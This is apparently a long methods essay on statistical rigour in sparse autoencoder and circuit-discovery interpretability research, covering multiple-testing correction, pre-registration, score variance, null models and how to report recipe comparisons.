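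Whether a result is significant after correction can depend on which tests are corrected together. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) tests latents that respond to a single token, layer by layer. For one set of SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, 24 of 25 layers were significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and the remaining layer had a *p*-value of 0.047. If the correction had covered only those 25 layers, all of them would have been significant, because the procedure only requires the largest *p*-value to be below 0.05. The correction presumably covered other experiments as well. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) instead corrects separately for each similarity measure and each setting, so it does not correct for the choice among measures and settings.

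Unreported choices are harder to correct for. Trying 12 layers, four similarity cutoffs, and shared fractions with and without dead latents gives 96 comparisons. If a paper reports only one, readers can't correct for the other 95. The researcher can account for them by including all 96 in the maximum statistic or by using separate runs to choose which one to test. Carlson suggests registering the choice of SAE before the analysis to prevent researchers from trying several and keeping the most favourable.

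### Pre-registration

*Pre-registration* means recording the predictions and the analysis before collecting the data that will test them. *PhysSAE* studies SAEs on small neural networks that learn to solve differential equations. It developed its analysis on some equations, then wrote five predictions about three others into the analysis code, with thresholds and scoring rules. Before training any network on the new equations, it stored a timestamped record with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file.

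One prediction was that the last hidden layer would represent each term of the network's own equation better than control networks do, where the controls were untrained or had learned other equations. To pass, a linear readout of the term had to explain a fraction of the variance at least 0.05 higher than it did in 95% of the controls. For the diffusion term of one equation, the readout explained 99% of the variance, compared with 15% for the controls. Another prediction was that the readout for the size of the solution, which any network represents easily, would not exceed the controls by that margin. All five predictions held, and 23 of their 24 individual items passed.

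The 24 items come from three equations and the same nine networks, so they are not 24 independent successes. The researchers also chose equations with sharp features that form or spread, because smooth solutions had not distinguished trained networks from controls. The predictions are therefore confirmed only for equations of that kind.

Researchers can fix a plan in advance and still report exceptions to it. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) sets each rule before the corresponding test on new data and reports failed replications. It also keeps one latent that missed the initial cutoff and explains why.

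A registered rule can still be a poor one. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen registered a rule for finding latents that switch the model to a different style when amplified or suppressed, and applied it to the 50 top-ranked Qwen latents. Across 12,000 generated texts, the rule flagged one candidate, which they rejected on inspection. It also missed the switch they already knew about, because it looked for a decrease in the number of certain marker words and that switch increases it.

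## Why a report without any testing is hard to trust

Suppose a paper states that "B finds more interpretable features than A" and supports this with the average score of one SAE from each recipe, without an interval or a test. The argument against relying on that sentence has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The reported difference comes from one draw of several random sources.
2. Those sources often produce differences as large as the one reported.
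3. The paper does not say how much the scores vary.
4. So a reader cannot tell the difference from chance.

The conclusion concerns what a reader can know. B may well be the better recipe, so the claim is undetermined, not false.

### One draw from several sources

An automatic interpretability score can vary by chance with the training seed, the sample of latents chosen for scoring, and the example texts given to the language model that explains each latent. Paulo and Belrose found that different seeds produce sets of latents with low overlap, but this doesn't by itself show that the scores vary, because two different sets of latents can have the same average score.

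Researchers choose other inputs, such as the collection of texts (the corpus) or the model that writes the explanations. These stay the same if the study is repeated with the same choices. If B leads only on Wikipedia articles, its lead isn't due to chance, but it applies to a much narrower range of text than the sentence suggests.

### How much the scores vary

The best variant was often different for each of Chanin's three training seeds, which supports the second premise. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) studied the scoring itself by changing one part of it at a time, using SAEs on Pythia-160M and on Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. The study used four corpora, five random draws of example texts, two explainer models, three paraphrases of each explanation and three SAE architectures.

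They calculated four scores. *Simulation* asks a language model to predict a latent's activations from its explanation, and correlates the predictions with the real values. *Detection* asks the model which texts activate the latent, and *fuzzing* asks whether the right tokens are marked within a text. *Purity* measures whether the texts with the highest activations all express the concept. For Pythia-160M, the variance from the five sources divides as follows:

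| Score | Corpus | Draw of texts | Explainer | Paraphrase | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38% | 50% | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| Detection | 60% | 20% | 11% | 8% | 1% |
| Fuzzing | 48% | 11% | 11% | 29% | 0% |
| Purity | 24% | 63% | 7% | 7% | 0% |

The largest share for architecture was 15%, for detection on Apertus-8B, which is about the same as the 17% share for the draw of texts. One Pythia latent received nearly the same explanation in all five draws, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

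These shares describe the scores of individual latents, while a comparison of SAEs uses averages over hundreds of them. Noise that is independent from latent to latent mostly cancels in an average. For example, the *intraclass correlation* of detection scores, the share of variance that reflects stable differences between latents, was only 0.18 across draws, so a single draw doesn't reliably show which latents are interpretable. But the average detection score stayed between 0.611 and 0.629.

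By contrast, the average simulation score ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across the five draws. With 239 latents and a standard deviation of about 0.3, independent draws should give averages within a few hundredths of each other, so something that affects all latents must have changed between draws. The largest gap between two architectures on this score was 0.44 standard deviations, or very roughly 0.15, much smaller than the range across draws.

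That gap would be statistically significant in a test that treated the latents as the sample. Even with 100 latents per SAE, the fewest in any condition of the study, the gap's 95% confidence interval would be about 0.16 to 0.72 standard deviations. This interval doesn't account for variation from sampling different texts. The gap would remain if new texts shifted both architectures' averages equally, but the published averages don't show whether they would.

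The study is weaker evidence that architecture matters little. It has one SAE of each architecture per language model, so it can't separate the effect of architecture from that of the training seed. A variance estimated from three values is also very uncertain. If the scores had no other noise, the variance's 95% interval would run from about 0.27 to 40 times the estimate. The published intervals are far narrower, presumably because they account only for variation from sampling latents.

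*Circuit discovery*, the search for the small set of connections in a network that produces a given behaviour, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, is a related method with similar instability. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the search on 100 bootstrap resamples of the input data, for three language models and three tasks. The average overlap between two circuits (connections in both, divided by connections in either) was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their connections.

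The overlap was 0.79 with newly generated data sets instead of resamples. New data is closer to a real repetition of a study, so 0.79 may be the fairer figure if the data sets were the same size.

The choice of settings had a larger effect. For one task on a Llama model, Méloux and colleagues changed how the method combines scores across inputs and how it disables a connection. The first version produced a circuit with 28 connections and the second produced one with 10. The published overlap of 0.086 implies that they shared only three. Yet the circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of inputs.

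These results are about circuits, so we can't use them to estimate how much SAE scores vary. Together with the SAE studies, they make the second premise plausible as a default, though it isn't true of every score, since the detection averages were stable.

### What papers report

Nobody appears to have counted how many SAE papers report results from several runs, confidence intervals or statistical tests, so a reader has to check the third premise one paper at a time. Some recent papers do report them. For example, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives bootstrap intervals and results across seeds, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives means and standard deviations over three seeds.

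Both papers include answers to a conference checklist that also accompanies the paper by Korznikov and colleagues. It includes questions about which sources of variability the error bars capture and whether they show standard deviations or standard errors. The distinction matters with few runs. The 95% interval for a mean of three runs extends 4.30/√3 ≈ 2.5 standard deviations on each side, so a bar of one standard deviation makes the estimate look much more precise than it is. An author can also truthfully answer "yes" to the question about reporting error bars when the bars capture only variation across test documents.

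The closest audits examined reporting practices other than statistical testing. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked ten interpretability papers for a section on *identification assumptions*, the conditions under which the evidence would establish a causal claim. None had one, though six discussed such assumptions in part. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and warn against treating the result as an estimate for the field. In a follow-up, two people found no such section in 30 papers, but they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, where one would be unlikely to appear.

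*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) measured how often claims go beyond the evidence. The average rate was 0.64 across 16 papers on circuit discovery, annotated mainly by a language model. The paper warns against citing this rate as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. Similarly, a missing confidence interval leaves a result unsupported but is not evidence against it.

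### Undetermined, not false

One run of each recipe is still some evidence, but its strength depends on how much results vary between runs. Suppose B's true lead is 0.009. If the standard deviation between runs is 0.0072, as in the invented data, a single run of B beats a single run of A about 81% of the time. The figure is 99.9% for a standard deviation of 0.002 and 62% for 0.02. The untested sentence doesn't show which case applies, so a reader who sees B ahead doesn't know how much to trust the result.

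The fourth step therefore needs a qualification. A reader can't work out the spread from two averages, but can supply it if they know it from earlier work on similar SAEs.

### Large effects, costs and exploration

A formal test is unnecessary when an effect is obviously large, but readers need a published spread to judge whether it is. Chanin considers one evaluation per SAE reliable for almost any plausible comparison on several benchmarks, including sae-probes and automatic interpretation, and he can say this because he measured the evaluation noise first. His thresholds apply to fixed SAEs, though, and the invented recipes needed a gap three times as large once retraining was included.

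A clear difference can also have an unexpected cause. *SAEBench* initially reported that ReLU SAEs had less feature absorption than other architectures, but after the training method was improved, they had the most. *SAEBench* attributes the original result to a high share of dead latents. Training more seeds with the original method would probably have reproduced the misleading result.

A more practical objection is that testing can take too much compute, a problem even for researchers who study variability. Méloux and colleagues calculated exact causal effects only for GPT-2 small because the calculation required too much compute for other models, and van der Ben and colleagues limited themselves to five draws partly for the same reason. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues, however, that many checks need little compute. A bootstrap can reuse stored activations, and some null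 models need only one pass through the network.

Repeating automatic interpretation is also cheap. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, estimated in 2024 that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 latents with an open model would cost $1,300. At that price, explaining 250 latents five times each would cost about a dollar.

This reply doesn't cover retraining, which a claim about training recipes requires. Retraining doesn't always take the most computing time. Chanin's twelve training runs took well under a tenth of the time his evaluations did. But the objection holds for an SAE with millions of latents on a frontier model. In that case, the researchers can limit their claim to the SAEs they trained, which requires no extra computing.

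*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. This seems right, because a researcher browsing latents for ideas doesn't need a *p*-value for each one, and requiring one could discourage useful observations. But "B finds more interpretable features than A" is a conclusion that someone may use to choose a recipe. Noise also makes exploration less efficient. In the study by van der Ben and colleagues, the ten latents with the highest simulation, detection or purity scores on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as expected by chance, or less. A researcher who inspects only the top ten is therefore looking at a nearly random selection.

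Omitting tests does not stop researchers from reporting selectively, because they can select a favourable average just as easily as a favourable *p*-value. Requiring tests may still encourage them to search for significant results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2011 paper in which Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn warned that undisclosed choices in data collection and analysis let psychologists present anything as significant. Psychology responded with pre-registration, larger samples and corrections for multiple testing. It is usually better to require an interval than a test, because an interval keeps attention on the size of the difference.

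### A significant result can measure the wrong thing

The most serious objection to testing is that statistical significance does not show that a score measures what the claim is about. Testing could do harm by making a bad score look more credible, and the money for ten more runs might be better spent on finding a good score. Chanin, who devoted much of his audit to noise, points out that any repeatable function of the latents would pass every test of repeatability, even if the function were arbitrary.

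He also trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, so he could calculate how well each SAE had recovered them. When the spurious correlation removal benchmark deleted many latents, its scores were negatively correlated with that recovery. With such a benchmark, more runs would make a researcher more confident in the worse SAE.

The objection is correct about what a test can establish, but it doesn't make an untested report more trustworthy. A score has to be repeatable before it can be valid. If the noise is unrelated to quality, a score's correlation with the quality it is supposed to measure cannot exceed the square root of its intraclass correlation:

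$$|\mathrm{corr}(\text{score}, \text{quality})| \le \sqrt{\mathrm{ICC}}.$$

For detection on a single draw, an intraclass correlation of 0.18 limits that correlation to 0.42 for individual latents, however good the score's design. Averaging five draws would raise the intraclass correlation to 5 × 0.18/(1 + 4 × 0.18) = 0.52, and the limit to 0.72. Van der Ben and colleagues also call reliability a precondition for validity, and do not claim to have tested validity.

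Some tests do help assess validity, if the null model represents a rival explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with BERT. Its simplest example uses a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The researchers passed 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged the activations over each sentence and correlated the main directions of variation in each layer with the sentiment of the review. Some correlations had *p*-values below 0.05, and a simple classifier predicted sentiment better than chance. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple testing, and they expect that a correction would remove the correlations.

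Researchers trained sentiment classifiers on each layer of pretrained BERT, using 1,000 sentences. All layers did much better than random guessing. The researchers then repeated the analysis on 100 copies of BERT with new random weights, which took the place of the shuffles in a permutation test. No layer of the pretrained network did significantly better than the random copies. Random guessing was the wrong comparison because a random network preserves much of the information in the words themselves. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, and its advantage over the random copies grew in the later layers.

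The same test can also support a claim. The researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations for the place names. The input embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. Passing them through randomised layers reduced this to about 38%, while passing them through the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the variance explained by the trained network was about 25 standard deviations above that of the randomised networks.

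### Four ways an explanation can fail

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four problems that researchers often group together as fragility. Tests help with some much more than others:

| Failure | Meaning | Example for SAEs | What testing can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result varies with seeds, data or settings, or lacks a correction for multiple tests | B leads because of a lucky seed | Measure the variation and correct for the number of tests |
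| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits poorly | No sum of a few directions reconstructs the activations well | Put an interval on the remaining error, but not reduce it |
| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two dictionaries reconstruct equally well with different latents | Reveal disagreement between runs, but not choose a winner |
| Mismatch between estimand and claim | The measured quantity is not the one in the claim | Probing accuracy stands in for interpretability | Rule out particular rivals with null models |

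The *estimand* is the quantity a study estimates. The randomised BERT example combines the first and last failures, because the uncorrected correlations are estimation error, and being able to read sentiment from a layer does not mean the network computes it.

The paper presents non-identifiability as the deepest of the four and illustrates it with a tiny network. An input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal units, $A$ and $B$, both copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Suppose we switch units off to find out which ones the network needs. The output stays the same whether we keep only $A$, only $B$, or both. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because $A$ and $B$ are interchangeable.

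More inputs would not distinguish the explanations either, and neither would a bootstrap, because each explanation would have exactly zero error on every resample. We can distinguish them by setting the units directly. If we force $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0, the output becomes 1, but the explanation that contains only $B$ predicts 0, so it is wrong. Forcing $B$ to 1 while $X$ is 0 rules out the explanation with only $A$ in the same way, which leaves the one with both units.

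Instability and non-identifiability are easy to confuse. Méloux and colleagues note that circuits can differ between samples just because the data is noisy, and that more data would then make them agree. SAEs can differ between seeds for the same reason. Repeated runs can show that SAEs disagree, but explaining why takes other evidence, such as longer training or artificial data with known directions.

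### Rewriting one sentence

The invented data for A and B can't support the original sentence at all, because the score is probing accuracy. A latent that identifies positive reviews accurately may still be active on many unrelated texts, so "more interpretable" has to go. Suppose the researchers also trained five SAEs whose decoder directions stayed fixed at random values, and these averaged 0.690. They could then write:

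> On one layer of one language model, five SAEs trained with recipe B had a mean single-latent probing accuracy of 0.730, and five trained with recipe A had 0.721. The difference is 0.009, with a 95% interval over training runs of −0.002 to 0.020 (Welch's method; permutation test, *p* = 0.095), so these data do not establish which recipe has the higher accuracy. Every run had its own seed, which set the initial weights and the batch order, and all runs used the same test tasks. Five SAEs with fixed random decoder directions averaged 0.690. We chose probing accuracy before training. We report comparisons of explained variance and agreement between seeds in the appendix.

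The training run is the unit of analysis, so the interval covers new seeds but not new tasks or models. The null model lets readers judge the size of B's lead. A scores 0.031 above random directions and B scores 0.040 above them, so the lead is almost a third of A's advantage. Readers can see from the two other scores how many chances the researchers had to find a difference. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* takes a similar approach to agreement, reporting every stability score next to the value for random dictionaries and treating pairs of seeds as dependent.

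To keep calling the latents "interpretable", the researchers would have to score explanations of them and report more about the scoring. In their checklist, van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to report the corpus, the number of example texts and how they were selected, the number of draws, the explainer model and its version, and at least one measure of stability. They suggest that an intraclass correlation below 0.5 signals unreliable scores. This rule is sensible for choosing individual latents, but the variation of the average matters more for comparing recipes. Detection would fail the check even though its average hardly changed between draws.

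Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a similar threshold for circuits, an average overlap above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Any fixed threshold is somewhat arbitrary, so the measured value is more useful than a pass or fail.

Standard reporting also lets readers compare papers. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two studies that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found both partly correct, but their methods differed too much for a direct comparison. The paper proposes a platform where researchers can add replications, criticisms and negative results after publication.

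Language-model benchmarks have the same problem. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* found that changing the prompt moved accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points. It recommends reporting a range of scores across reasonable setups.

### What one released run can support

A user who has downloaded a single SAE can still draw firm conclusions about it by resampling documents. This is enough if they plan to monitor or steer a model with that SAE, because they don't need to know how an SAE from another training run would perform.

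A single run can also show that a training recipe can produce a certain kind of latent, such as one that detects Arabic script on new documents and has the expected effect when its contribution is deleted. It can't show how often the recipe will do so. Null models also work with one run, since a user can compare the SAE with many random dictionaries or repeat the scoring with shuffled labels.

When each recipe has only one run, a claim about the recipes needs an estimate of the spread between runs from another source. Suppose the second recipe's released SAE scores 0.03 higher in probing accuracy than the first's, and an earlier study of similar SAEs found the same standard deviation between runs as in the invented data, 0.0072. Two single runs would then have to differ by about 0.024 to be significant, so the result would favour the second recipe. But this conclusion depends on the earlier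 study's estimate. If the standard deviation were 0.01, the threshold would be 0.033 and the same difference would not be significant.
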